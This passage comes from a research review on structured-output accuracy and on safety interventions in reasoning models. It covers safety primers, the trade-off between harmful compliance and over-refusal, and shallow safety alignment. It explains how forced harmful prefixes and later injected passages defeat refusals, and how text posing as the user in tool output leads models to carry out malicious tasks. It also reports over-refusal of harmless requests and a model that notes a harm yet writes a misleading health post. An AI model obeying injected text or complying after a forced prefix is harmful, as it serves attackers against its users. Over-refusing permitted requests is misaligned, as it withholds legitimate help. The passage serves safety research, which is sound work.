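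Checking every token also takes time. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), constrained decoding took 3.6 to 8.2 times as long as a plain prompt on GSM8K. A better prompt can sometimes avoid that delay. GPT-4o gave no usable answers with the plain prompt, but 95.2% of its answers were correct and usable after the researchers optimised the prompt.

### Do imposed formats lower reasoning accuracy?

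*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) began the dispute by comparing ordinary text with JSON and two other formats. On GSM8K, asking for JSON with named fields lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76.0% to 49.3%, even though software could read all but 0.13% of its JSON. Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 23.4%, probably in large part because 60% of its JSON was unreadable. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy hardly changed. Restricting the output helped on several classification tasks, which need little reasoning.

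Tam and colleagues also tested JSON mode, a provider setting that guarantees valid JSON. It did especially badly on Last Letter, which involves joining the last letters of several words. GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every response, so it answered before explaining. GPT-4o mini, a later model, scored 91.7% on GSM8K with a setting that enforced a full schema (a fixed set of fields), compared with 94.6% in ordinary text. On Last Letter, it did slightly better with the schema than in ordinary text.

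In November 2024, Kurt challenged the results in *Say What You Mean*, written on behalf of .txt, a company that sells tools for structured output. Castillo accepted much of this criticism in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*. He agreed that the results for Llama 3 8B came mostly from poor prompts, unfair comparisons and the use of a language model to extract answers. But his own tests still found that structured output could reduce performance.

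Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. They tested six open models on maths, science and logic problems in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The averages were:

| Condition | Accuracy | Responses in valid format |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | Not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
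| Format requested and enforced by a grammar | 55.7% | 92.2% |

Most of the loss came from asking for a format. When asked, the models usually wrote less, by a median of 162 tokens, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. So a format seems to do harm mainly by shortening or redirecting the reasoning. Redirecting it can also help. On logic puzzles, one model tended to start filling in a table before it had worked through the clues. JSON's reasoning field made it go through the clues in order, and its accuracy rose.

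Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost little or no accuracy when asked for a particular format. But enforcing the format can still greatly reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on MATH-500 when a grammar enforced XML, compared with 2.7 points when it was only asked for XML. Under the grammar, it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON but not other grammars. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) raises a similar concern that models with fewer than three billion parameters may produce a wrong answer in a valid schema.

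Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models and found that enforcement never lowered average accuracy when the prompt and required format stayed the same. The table shows percent accuracy for four of the models before and after enforcement. "JSON throughout" puts the reasoning in a JSON field, while "JSON at end" lets the model reason in ordinary text first.

| Model | GSM8K, JSON throughout | GSM8K, JSON at end | Last Letter, JSON throughout | Last Letter, JSON at end |
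|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 42.1 → 71.8 | 74.7 → 77.8 | 0 → 2.0 | 53.6 → 71.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 → 86.7 | 82.9 → 86.7 | 0 → 43.8 | 42.5 → 56.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 → 90.9 | 89.4 → 91.4 | 75.6 → 79.6 | 72.0 → 76.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 91.2 → 91.9 | 90.4 → 93.9 | 23.1 → 88.9 | 87.6 → 92.8 |

Much of the disagreement with Lee and colleagues comes from scoring. Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer even from invalid output, so they measured reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues counted unreadable answers as wrong, including valid JSON inside a code fence. Gemma's 0% on GSM8K is therefore weak evidence of poor arithmetic, since only 0.2% of its responses passed the format check.

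Nguyen and colleagues also constrained the answer itself, requiring exactly four letters on Last Letter. In one case, a model correctly listed "o, y, a, a" but wrote "oya", and the rule turned this into "oyaa". For Llama 3 8B with JSON at the end, the whole 17.4-point gain came from the length rule, and enforcing the format alone added nothing. Such rules are useful when the task reveals what a valid answer looks like, but they repair the answer after the reasoning is done.

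### Reasoning first, formatting afterwards

Two studies got better results by letting the model reason before it had to follow a format. Lee and colleagues asked for an ordinary answer, then had the model reformat it in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy over asking for the format directly in 42 of 72 comparisons and reduced it in two, but roughly doubled the number of tokens. Turning on the thinking block helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. In the method from *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, the model writes an unconstrained draft, then generates its final answer under the grammar with the draft in its context. This raised the share of answers that were both correct and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K.

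A single call can be enough. In an earlier paper, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produced a trigger token, then switched to constrained output. In the later tests, the trigger was the end-of-response token, so the software started the JSON where the response would otherwise have ended. This added fewer than 15 tokens on average.

Nguyen and colleagues also forced "Let's think step by step" at the start of the free reasoning. Across seven recent models, the phrase raised GSM8K accuracy by 0.8 points on average and 2.5 at most, far below the 30-point gain Kojima and colleagues reported in 2022. The GSM8K prompts already told the models to think step by step, so the forced opening had much less to add. On the 2026 AIME competition, three of four models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6, though scores on so few problems vary by several points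 from run to run.

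## Do inserted safety checks make models safer?

Inserting a few words about safety into a model's reasoning usually makes it refuse more harmful requests. Two early studies, of SafePath and Thinking Intervention, reported large safety gains with few drawbacks. But when a Princeton group tested three such methods on harder requests, every drop in compliance with harmful requests came with a rise in refusals of harmless ones.

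### A safety primer at the start of the reasoning

In *SAFEPATH*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to open the thinking block with a fixed safety primer, "Let's think about safety first", when a request is harmful. The safety training covers only the primer's eight tokens, so the model gets no examples of safe reasoning or refusals after the primer.

The experiments used two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, which comply readily with harmful requests. The 7B model trained on 400 harmful prompts, and the 8B model on 40 harmful prompts and 40 maths solutions. Training the 8B model took 1.5 minutes, while training it to refuse outright took over seven hours, largely because that method ran for 10,000 steps instead of 20.

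The table shows scores before and after SafePath training. Lower is better in the first four rows, and higher is better in the last three.

| Test | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (direct harmful requests) | 49.2 → 10.4 | 37.3 → 0.0 |
| BeaverTails (subtler harmful requests) | 41.4 → 12.7 | 36.2 → 7.7 |
| DAN (jailbreak prompts shared online) | 79.0 → 8.3 | 82.7 → 5.7 |
| PAIR (a program rewrites the request until it works) | 66.3 → 27.5 | 95.0 → 26.3 |
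| MATH-500 | 94.8 → 94.4 | 90.4 → 84.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 46.7 → 46.7 | 53.3 → 50.0 |
| GPQA (science) | 54.6 → 51.0 | 44.4 → 48.0 |

The safety gains are large, but the StrongReject score comes from only 60 prompts, so a score of zero doesn't rule out occasional failures. The drop on AIME is one problem out of 30, while the 6.4-point drop on MATH-500 is harder to dismiss because it amounts to 32 problems out of 500. It is also larger than the drops from outright refusal training (to 86.6) and SafeChain (to 86.2), which trains a model on examples of safe reasoning.

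The trained 8B model also used the primer in places where it had not been trained to. It wrote the phrase an average of 1.7 times per StrongReject prompt and more than eight times per PAIR prompt, often partway through its reasoning. Jeung and colleagues interpret this as the model repeating its safety check when a request pushes it towards an unsafe answer. The model may instead just be repeating the phrase because it was the only thing the safety examples taught. It also wrote the phrase on maths problems, about once every five problems.

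The wording of the primer affects both safety and accuracy. The researchers trained the same 8B model with "I think it's a harmful request" and, separately, with a phrase saying that it couldn't answer for safety reasons. Both lowered the BeaverTails score further, to 2.7 and 2.0. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 47.6% and 75.8%, because the models sometimes produced the phrase on a maths problem and then stopped. "Let's think about safety first" doesn't say whether the request is harmful, so a model that uses it by mistake can still solve the problem.

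### Primers and closed thinking blocks without training

An operator can also force the primer into every request without training the model. Jeung and colleagues call this the zero-shot version, and they compared it with two insertions from the SafeChain paper that cut reasoning short. ZeroThink closes the thinking block as soon as it opens, as ThinkLess does to save tokens. LessThink inserts a first-person statement that the model can answer without much thinking, then closes the block.

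In each cell below, the first figure is the average harmfulness score on StrongReject and BeaverTails, and the second is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH-500.

| Distilled model | No insertion | ZeroThink | LessThink | Safety primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.0 / 52.2 | 6.9 / 37.0 | 34.8 / 37.8 | 38.9 / 49.5 |
| 7B | 45.3 / 65.3 | 4.3 / 47.3 | 15.2 / 40.8 | 18.5 / 64.7 |
| 8B | 36.8 / 62.7 | 4.1 / 57.2 | 10.2 / 36.6 | 15.3 / 62.2 |
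| 14B | 32.9 / 75.6 | 4.3 / 45.5 | 5.0 / 47.0 | 13.3 / 76.1 |
| 32B | 25.9 / 74.9 | 3.0 / 55.2 | 4.5 / 49.9 | 11.8 / 74.1 |

The empty block gave the lowest harmfulness score for every model, so in these models much of the harm depends on the reasoning. It also lowered accuracy by 5 to 30 points. The primer cut harmfulness by more than half in all but the smallest model. It left average accuracy nearly unchanged, although the 8B model lost almost 10 points on MATH-500 and gained 8 on GPQA.

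Training worked better than forcing the primer. On StrongReject, the 8B model scored 9.8 with the forced primer and 0.0 after training. The trained model uses the primer selectively instead of having it applied every time.

Neither set of results shows how the models treated harmless requests that sound dangerous. The main tests of ordinary ability are maths, science, coding and general knowledge questions, and a model could answer all of these yet still refuse to explain how to kill a Python process.

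### Wording, position and length

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* tested distilled DeepSeek-R1 models on XSTest, which has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones with alarming words in them. Without intervention, the models answered nearly all the harmless requests but refused fewer than 20% of the harmful ones. Opening the thinking block with "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant" raised refusals of harmful requests by about 40 percentage points. The share of harmless requests answered fell by less than 2 percentage points for the 14B and 32B models, and by more for the 7B model.

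The inserted sentence made a bigger difference in these safety tests than in the same researchers' instruction-following tests. With a safety reminder already in the prompt, it raised the 32B model's refusals of harmful requests by about another 30 percentage points, and the model still answered about 97% of harmless requests. With the best combination, which used a prompt telling the model to put safety before other goals, the model refused about 75% of harmful requests and answered about 95% of harmless ones.

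As in those tests, Jeung and colleagues found on StrongReject that a safety sentence worked better at the start of the reasoning than at the end. They compared their primer, placed at the start, with a similar phrase at the end, "Wait, lastly we need to think about safety". Harmfulness was 30.4 points lower with the primer for the 7B model and 18.1 points lower for the 8B model. By the end, the reasoning may already contain a detailed plan for the answer, and a single sentence has to outweigh all of that text.

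On XSTest, a short safety sentence only slightly reduced the share of harmless requests answered. A longer and more detailed text made the 32B model refuse more harmful requests, but it also answered fewer harmless ones. Switching the sentence from "I" to "you" made hardly any difference.

### Checks during the reasoning

Two other methods, progressive self-reflection (PSR; Phan, Li and Lei, 2025) and SafeRemind (Kim, Jin and colleagues, 2026), intervene while the model is reasoning. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora rebuilt both for their retest at Princeton (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026), using the following settings.

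In PSR, the software pauses the model every 32 tokens. It copies the reasoning so far, adds a question to the copy asking whether the text is harmful, and has the model answer in at most eight tokens. If the answer is yes, the software discards the last 32 tokens and samples new ones. If the answer is no, the reasoning continues. The question never stays in the reasoning, so PSR filters what the model writes without adding to it. The researchers allowed four rounds of reflection per request. If every check uses a round, the checks end after 128 tokens, which is early in most reasoning.

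SafeRemind looks for moments when the model seems to be settling on a decision. It uses entropy, which is close to zero when one next token dominates. The software compares the entropy Hₜ at each position with that of the neighbouring ten-token window, and steps in when

Hₜ < μ − 1.5σ,

where μ is the average in the window and σ the standard deviation. It then adds "Wait, let me think again. Does this request involve potentially harmful content?" and lets the model go on. It can do this up to three times per request.

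If the window has an average entropy of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the threshold is 0.6, so a token with an entropy of 0.5 triggers the reminder. If the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold is −0.45, and no token can trigger the reminder because entropy is never negative. The rule therefore applies only when the model goes from steady uncertainty to sudden confidence. This could happen when the model starts to comply with a request, but it could equally happen when the model is finishing a long word.

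### The Princeton retest

In June 2026, Ri and colleagues compared PSR, SafeRemind and the zero-shot SafePath primer on four open reasoning models. They used 2,500 harmful prompts, including 2,000 disguised requests from WildJailbreak and 500 expert-written prompts on national security and public safety from FORTRESS. They also used 2,885 harmless prompts from three collections designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Four classifiers labeled each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers averaged the labels.

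Each cell gives the harmful-compliance rate and then the over-refusal rate, in percent.

| Model | No insertion | PSR | SafeRemind | Safety primer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 30.7 / 49.1 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 31.9 / 71.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 22.5 / 48.8 |

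No method lowered both harmful compliance and over-refusal for any model. The primer had the largest effect on Olmo, cutting harmful compliance from 70.6% to 30.7% but raising over-refusal from 21.2% to 49.1%. All three methods roughly doubled Phi's over-refusal. With the primer, Phi refused 71.9% of the harmless requests but only 68.1% of the harmful ones. That is possible because the harmless prompts are meant to look dangerous and many of the harmful ones are meant to look innocent.

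If the primer only made a model more cautious, it should multiply the odds of refusal by about the same factor for harmful and harmless requests. If it improved the model's judgement, the factor should be much larger for harmful requests. The refusal rates imply factors for harmful and harmless requests, respectively, of 5.4 and 3.6 for Olmo, 3.1 and 2.4 for Qwen, 1.2 and 1.2 for GPT-OSS, and 1.9 and 4.1 for Phi. These figures are rough because each rate averages over very different prompts. They suggest that the primer raised the odds of refusal somewhat more for harmful requests in Olmo and Qwen, about equally for both in GPT-OSS, and more for harmless requests in Phi.

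An operator might still choose to use the primer. If fulfilling a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the primer is worth using with Olmo as long as the model gets fewer than about 13 borderline harmless requests for each disguised harmful one. For Phi, the limit is about four. A public chatbot probably gets far more borderline harmless requests than disguised harmful ones, but a service that attackers often target might not.

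Ri and colleagues also tested six methods that train the model, and none lowered both rates either. ThinkSafe, for example, reduced Qwen's harmful compliance from 86.9% to 30.9% but raised its over-refusal from 6.0% to 44.6%. The trained version of SafePath was not among the six, so it remains untested on prompts like these.

### How early the outcome becomes predictable

Ri and colleagues argue that inserted checks mostly produce refusals because these models do little real deliberation about safety. They tested this in several ways.

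For the first test, they recorded the model's internal representation at the first token of its reasoning and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95, where guessing would give 0.5. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen refused request higher than a randomly chosen fulfilled one. The first word of the reasoning was almost useless for the same prediction. The signal was weak through most of the request and rose sharply at the end, just before the reasoning began.

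The probe could predict an outcome that is not yet settled, because some requests are obviously harmful and a person who saw only the request could often guess what the model would do. The researchers compared the probe with the first word of the reasoning but not with a classifier that reads the request, so it is unclear how much of the signal reflects a decision and how much reflects the topic. The probe was also wrong in about 12–24% of cases, averaged over refusals and compliant answers.

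The second test looked for the point at which answers stop varying. The researchers sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its length, and generated eight answers from every cut. If *q* is the share of those answers that refuse, the variation at that cut is

4q(1 − q),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all eight agree. Seven refusals and one compliant answer give about 0.44. The average was already below 0.2 at the 20% mark in every model, and it fell further with longer prefixes. If every prefix had the same split, 0.2 would mean that about 95% of answers agreed.

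Even if a model's samples agree at each cut, its answer may change from one cut to another. A model could refuse every time after 20% of its reasoning and comply every time after all of it, and the variation would be zero at both points. Comparing answers with and without reasoning tests for such changes more directly. For 70–97% of prompts, the majority verdict over 32 samples stayed the same when the researchers turned reasoning on. Where it changed, reasoning mostly made Qwen, Olmo and Phi comply more often with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS refused both more often. Forcing the models to reason past their natural stopping point made little further difference.

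In the third test, Ri and colleagues examined changes of mind within the text. For example, a model might write that a request sounds dangerous and then that the user is only writing a novel. Three commercial models labelled every sentence in a sample of traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15–34% of traces contained a change between refusal and compliance. For each change, the researchers generated 100 answers from the text before it and 100 from the text after it. Between 71% and 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the answer. Around three-quarters of the changes occurred when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed.

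When a change of stance did affect the answers, it moved them in the direction the text implied 87–98% of the time. So these models can deliberate about safety in a way that affects their answers, but they seldom do. If an inserted check raised the refusal rate by making this happen more often, that would be good evidence for the check.

In the retest, the safety primer reduced Olmo's changes of stance from 1.43 to 0.56 per trace, and those that affected the answer from 0.19 to 0.03. Across all models and methods, 22 of 24 such comparisons showed a decline. Olmo's over-refusal rate of 49% makes it hard to argue that it needed fewer changes because it was right from the start, though a model that begins with a warning does have less reason to raise one later. These results fit the earlier account of forced prefixes, in which reasoning that opens with a warning tends to continue cautiously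 and end in a refusal.

The researchers tested the inserted checks on four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. The early signal also appeared in Qwen3-32B, but they did not test the checks on that model. Much larger models might use their reasoning differently.

### Why the early results looked better

Some of the difference comes from the models. The distilled DeepSeek-R1 models in the early studies had little safety training and refused almost nothing, so an inserted sentence could greatly reduce harmful compliance, and over-refusal started out very low. Phi and GPT-OSS already refused about 40% of the borderline harmless prompts before a check was inserted. Qwen3-8B is the closest of the four to the distilled models, and it had one of the better tradeoffs. The primer reduced its harmful compliance by 18.7 points and increased its over-refusal by 7.5 points.

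The harmful prompts in the retest were also much harder. Without any insertion, Qwen3-8B complied with 30.1% of StrongReject prompts, compared with 85.7% of those from WildJailbreak and 91.2% of those from FORTRESS. Jeung and colleagues tested disguised requests only on the trained models; their zero-shot results cover only StrongReject and BeaverTails. Ri and colleagues left out the easier sets because the safest models comply with so few of those prompts that an intervention would have little room to show an effect. They say that Phi and GPT-OSS complied with under 2% of AdvBench and StrongReject prompts, but their detailed results give about 4% and 10–11%, which leaves some room for an effect.

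XSTest is a lenient measure of over-refusal. Without any insertion, the four models refused 1.1–11.1% of its harmless requests and 6.4–58.1% of those from OR-Bench. Almost half of the retest's harmless prompts came from OR-Bench. An inserted sentence that raises refusals by 2 points on XSTest could therefore raise them far more on OR-Bench. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because nobody has run the Thinking Intervention sentence on the Princeton prompts or reported XSTest results for the retest's three methods.

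The scoring method may affect the results as much as the prompts do. Two papers on other defences, *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), also report how often an unmodified Qwen3-8B complied with harmful requests. The table gives these rates as percentages, with a dash where a paper didn't use that test.

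| Test | Ri and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (direct) | 11.9 | 1.7 | – |
| StrongReject (direct) | 30.1 | – | 26.4 |
| WildJailbreak (disguised) | 85.7 | 40.3 | 51.2 |
| FORTRESS (disguised) | 91.2 | 52.2 | – |

The same model on the same collection of prompts looks twice as unsafe in one paper as in another. The papers use different samples, settings and methods of judging responses. Ri and colleagues checked whether a response was a refusal, while Zheng and colleagues used Llama Guard, a classifier that detects unsafe content. A vague or evasive reply to a disguised request counts as compliance under the refusal test but as safe under Llama Guard. StrongReject's usual scoring, which Jeung and colleagues used, also measures how specific and convincing an answer is. If an inserted check makes answers harmless without making them refusals,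 the refusal test misses the improvement. The retest may therefore understate the safety gain, although the rise in over-refusal would remain.

Ri and colleagues used one fixed reminder throughout their reimplementation of SafeRemind, though the method can also have a language model write a reminder for each request. A reminder that names the specific danger might help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones better than a generic reminder does.

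### Noticing a risk without acting on it

A model can write that a request is dangerous and then fulfil it. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks Qwen3-14B for a blog post recommending an essential oil as a treatment for schizophrenia, and the prompt includes a reminder to be responsible. The model writes in its reasoning that it shouldn't spread harmful information, looks for a compromise, and then produces the post, including an invented testimonial.

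The researchers counted how often words such as "harmful" or "illegal" appeared in the reasoning and how often the model refused. With the safety reminder, Qwen3-14B mentioned risk almost every time, but on disguised requests it refused noticeably less often. A reminder can therefore put safety into the reasoning without changing the answer. Counting keywords is a crude test, because a model may write "this isn't harmful" about an innocent request.

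Their method, Self-Guard, combines the reminder with activation steering. The researchers took 1,000 harmful requests and averaged the model's internal representation at the last token, both with and without the reminder. The difference between the two averages is a vector *v* that stands for the reminder's effect. When the model is in use, the software adds the reminder to the prompt and also adds the vector to the representation,

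h″ = h′ + λv,

where h′ is the representation with the reminder already in the prompt and λ sets the strength. In effect, the model gets a stronger dose of the same reminder.

The reminder accounted for most of the improvement. On WildJailbreak, Qwen3-8B's harmful compliance fell from 40.3% to 10.4% with the reminder alone and to 8.0% with steering added. Zheng and colleagues measure over-refusal with the XSTest F1 score, where higher is better. It rose from 0.831 to 0.926 with the reminder, then fell to 0.920 with steering added. In the 4B and 14B models, steering also prevented a few more harmful answers and lowered the XSTest score by 0.02 to 0.03. These drops are small, but they are in the same direction as the Princeton results, and XSTest would probably not reveal a larger increase in over-refusal.

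### Deciding before the reasoning begins

If the outcome is largely predictable before reasoning starts, a developer could try to improve that early judgement instead of adding checks later. PreSafe, a method from Chen and colleagues, takes this approach. They started from the finding that three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models were much safer with reasoning turned off, which matches the ZeroThink results. The models seemed able to distinguish which requests to refuse, but to lose that ability once they started reasoning.

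PreSafe inserts no text when the model is in use. Its training has three steps:

1. The researchers record which requests a safe model refuses. The safe model can be the same reasoning model with its reasoning turned off.
2. They train a small classifier to predict those refusals from the text of the request. The classifier gives each request a probability of refusal, including requests the safe model never saw.
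3. They fine-tune the reasoning model to refuse harmful requests immediately and to reason normally about the rest. At the same time, a small added layer has to predict the classifier's probability from the model's representation of the request.

The total loss is L = L(task) + λL(align), where L(task) is the loss on refusals and normal answers and L(align) is the loss on the added layer's predictions. The error in those predictions also changes the model's own weights, so training pushes the model to represent information about risk before it generates any reasoning. The developer discards the classifier and the added layer after training.

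Across six models, harmful compliance fell from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1% on StrongReject, and from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8% on a 250-prompt subset of WildJailbreak. The early prediction seems to matter. When Chen and colleagues removed only the second term for the distilled 7B model, harmful compliance on WildJailbreak was 53.6%, compared with 18.8% for the full method. The two distilled models they checked on maths and science tests kept about the same accuracy.

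The evidence on over-refusal is weaker. Chen and colleagues measured it on 500 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, not on borderline requests. With PreSafe, refusals rose from 4.0% to 11.4% in the distilled 7B model but fell slightly in Qwen3-8B, from 11.8% to 10.8%. The starting rates are oddly high. Ri and colleagues found that unmodified Qwen3-8B refused only 1.1% of XSTest's harmless requests, which sound far more alarming than Alpaca's. Chen and colleagues' judge may have counted other unhelpful answers as refusals.

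Ri and colleagues also did not retest PreSafe, so it is unknown whether it would escape the trade-off on their prompts. Its training makes the early decision more accurate on the kinds of request the classifier has learned to recognise. When the classifier is wrong, the model learns to refuse before reasoning about the context, even though that reasoning could help it recognise that a dangerous-sounding request is harmless. The safety block of Miao and colleagues instead has the model judge the request after reasoning, but their over-refusal test was also easy for the original models.

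## Why can a forced opening defeat refusals, and can models be made to recover?

Safety training mostly changes how a model begins its answer to a harmful request. A forced prefix replaces that beginning, and the model then continues much as it would have without the training. Developers can make models go back to refusing, in some tests even after thousands of tokens of harmful text. Researchers disagree about how many harmless requests this causes models to refuse, and they have done little testing against attackers who know about the fix and try to bypass it.

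### Measuring the depth of safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, named this pattern shallow safety alignment. They compared safety-trained models with their base models, the versions that existed before chat and safety training. Both versions read a harmful request x and the start of a harmful answer h, and each gives probabilities for the next token. At position *k*, the difference between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

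Dₖ = Σ S(v) × ln [S(v) / B(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary,

where S(v) is the safety-trained model's probability for v given x and h₁, …, hₖ₋₁, and B(v) is the base model's. The researchers averaged Dₖ over 330 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer from a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Suppose that at the first position the trained model assigns 98% probability to words that begin a refusal, and the base model assigns them 10%. If all other words are grouped together, the divergence is about 2.16. If ten tokens later the trained model assigns 6% probability to returning to a refusal and the base model assigns 5%, the divergence is about 0.001. The curves for Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B had this general shape, with far higher divergence over the first few tokens than later.

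A model can pass ordinary safety tests in this condition because the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, …, hₙ | x, h₁).

Suppose a base model starts a harmful answer half the time and, once started, completes it 80% of the time. It then produces a complete harmful answer 40% of the time. If training cuts the chance of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the completion rate, the total falls to 0.08%. Forcing the opening means the answer always starts, so the total rises to 80%.

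A model can continue a refusal without any safety training. Llama-2-7B's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to only 2.1% when Qi and colleagues forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B's base version, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training therefore only has to teach a model to start a refusal. The trained versions did this, opening about 96% of their replies with one or two stock phrases.

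The researchers also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The probabilities of the first few tokens changed most, and harmful compliance rose from 1.5% to 88.9%. With a modified training objective that kept the probabilities of those tokens close to their original values, harmful compliance was 4.6%.

Two later methods produce a different curve. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a divergence that stays high throughout answers to safety-related requests and low on general ones. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before writing a decision token, and the divergence spreads over the assessment and peaks near the decision. But the divergence measures only how much training changed the probabilities. A model that had learned a new writing style would also have a high curve, so supporting a claim of deeper safety still requires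 testing the model with harmful text already in its answer.

### Why the training leaves later tokens alone

Qi and colleagues attribute this weakness to the training data. People who write example refusals don't start with part of a harmful answer and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it almost never gets a penalty for continuing one.

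Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that once a refusal is under way, the base model already predicts much of the rest, so the gradients are small and training on later tokens changes the model little. Their proof assumes that the base model's probability for the next token comes close to 1 after the first few positions. When they measured this probability in two base models, it rose sharply and then settled at around 0.5, which they treat as only a soft version of the assumption. At 0.5, the gradient on the token's score is still half its maximum, so the argument explains some of the concentration but hardly all of it. The argument also covers later tokens of refusals, whereas the divergence curves follow harmful answers. Ordinary refusal training never includes such answers, and their absence seems to be the more important cause.

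*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives another reason: early tokens influence every later prediction, so they receive gradient from more terms of the loss.

After a forced prefix, a model still represents a harmful request as harmful, even as it complies. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports on four models that complied after a forced prefix with requests they would otherwise refuse. A probe for harmfulness, applied to the models' internal representations, scored 0.91–0.98 on these requests, as high as on the ones they refused. Copying the internal state of a refusal into the model restored the refusal. The paper also compares these models with base models and concludes that the prefix works through ordinary continuation, not by disabling a special safety mechanism.

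Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, tracked the signals token by token and found more damage. Both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal weakened as the forced text went on. The refusal signal fell to the level of a harmless request, while the harmfulness signal stayed above that level. The two papers disagree about how much of the harmfulness signal survives, possibly because they use different measures, but both find that enough remains for a repair to use.

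### Older and newer rates

Qi and colleagues forced Llama-2-7B-Chat to begin its response with the first tokens of a harmful answer. Its harmful-compliance rate was 42.1% with five forced tokens and 57.0% with 40. Llama 2 dates from 2023, but small open models have not become more resistant since. The table shows the rates, in percent, that Yang and colleagues measured in undefended models on StrongReject.

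| Model | No forced text | Short fixed opening | First 500 tokens of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 65.2 | 90.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.0 | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 77.3 | 91.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 67.7 | 90.7 |

The researchers turned reasoning off in the Qwen models, so the table doesn't show whether a thinking block would have helped. A classifier judged only the text the model wrote after the forced part, so the high rates in the last column don't come from the inserted text.

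There is less evidence for large commercial models. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, found that Claude Sonnet 4 refused fewer than a quarter of AdvBench requests after 100 forced tokens. They looked for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a vague or useless continuation counted as a failure to refuse. Their rates are therefore hard to compare with those in the table.

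### Who controls the assistant's turn

A safety primer is also a forced prefix, so it protects a model only if the operator alone controls what text is inserted into the assistant's turn. Someone who runs an open-weight model can leave the primer out or add text after it.

Later text can outweigh an earlier refusal. Lyu and colleagues let a refusal run for a random number of tokens and then inserted a short harmful passage. Harmful compliance exceeded 75% in both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B. It generally rose with the length of the passage, but even ten tokens had a large effect. These answers already opened with a refusal, so a deeper refusal at the start would not have solved the problem.

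A company that serves a model from its own machines has more options. It can refuse to accept text for the assistant's turn or run a check after any text the customer supplies.

### Forged control tokens

Preventing customers from writing in the assistant's turn does not help if the software converts a user's typed characters into the chat template's control tokens, because the user could then write text that appears to come from the system or the assistant.

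The standard remedy reserves certain tokens for the template and keeps them out of everything else. *StruQ* (2024) describes one such design:

1. The software puts the developer's instructions and the outside data into separate sections, divided by reserved tokens.
2. A filter removes the reserved tokens from the data, along with some text that resembles them.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples with instructions in both sections and trains it to follow only those in the instruction section.

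Blocking the real control tokens is not enough, because models also respond to imitations made of ordinary text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) tested this by injecting text that looked like a user message into what a tool returns to a model, such as the contents of an email. As a baseline, they measured how often the model carried out the same malicious task when the user really asked for it.

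| Model | Real user asks | Injected text poses as the user |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
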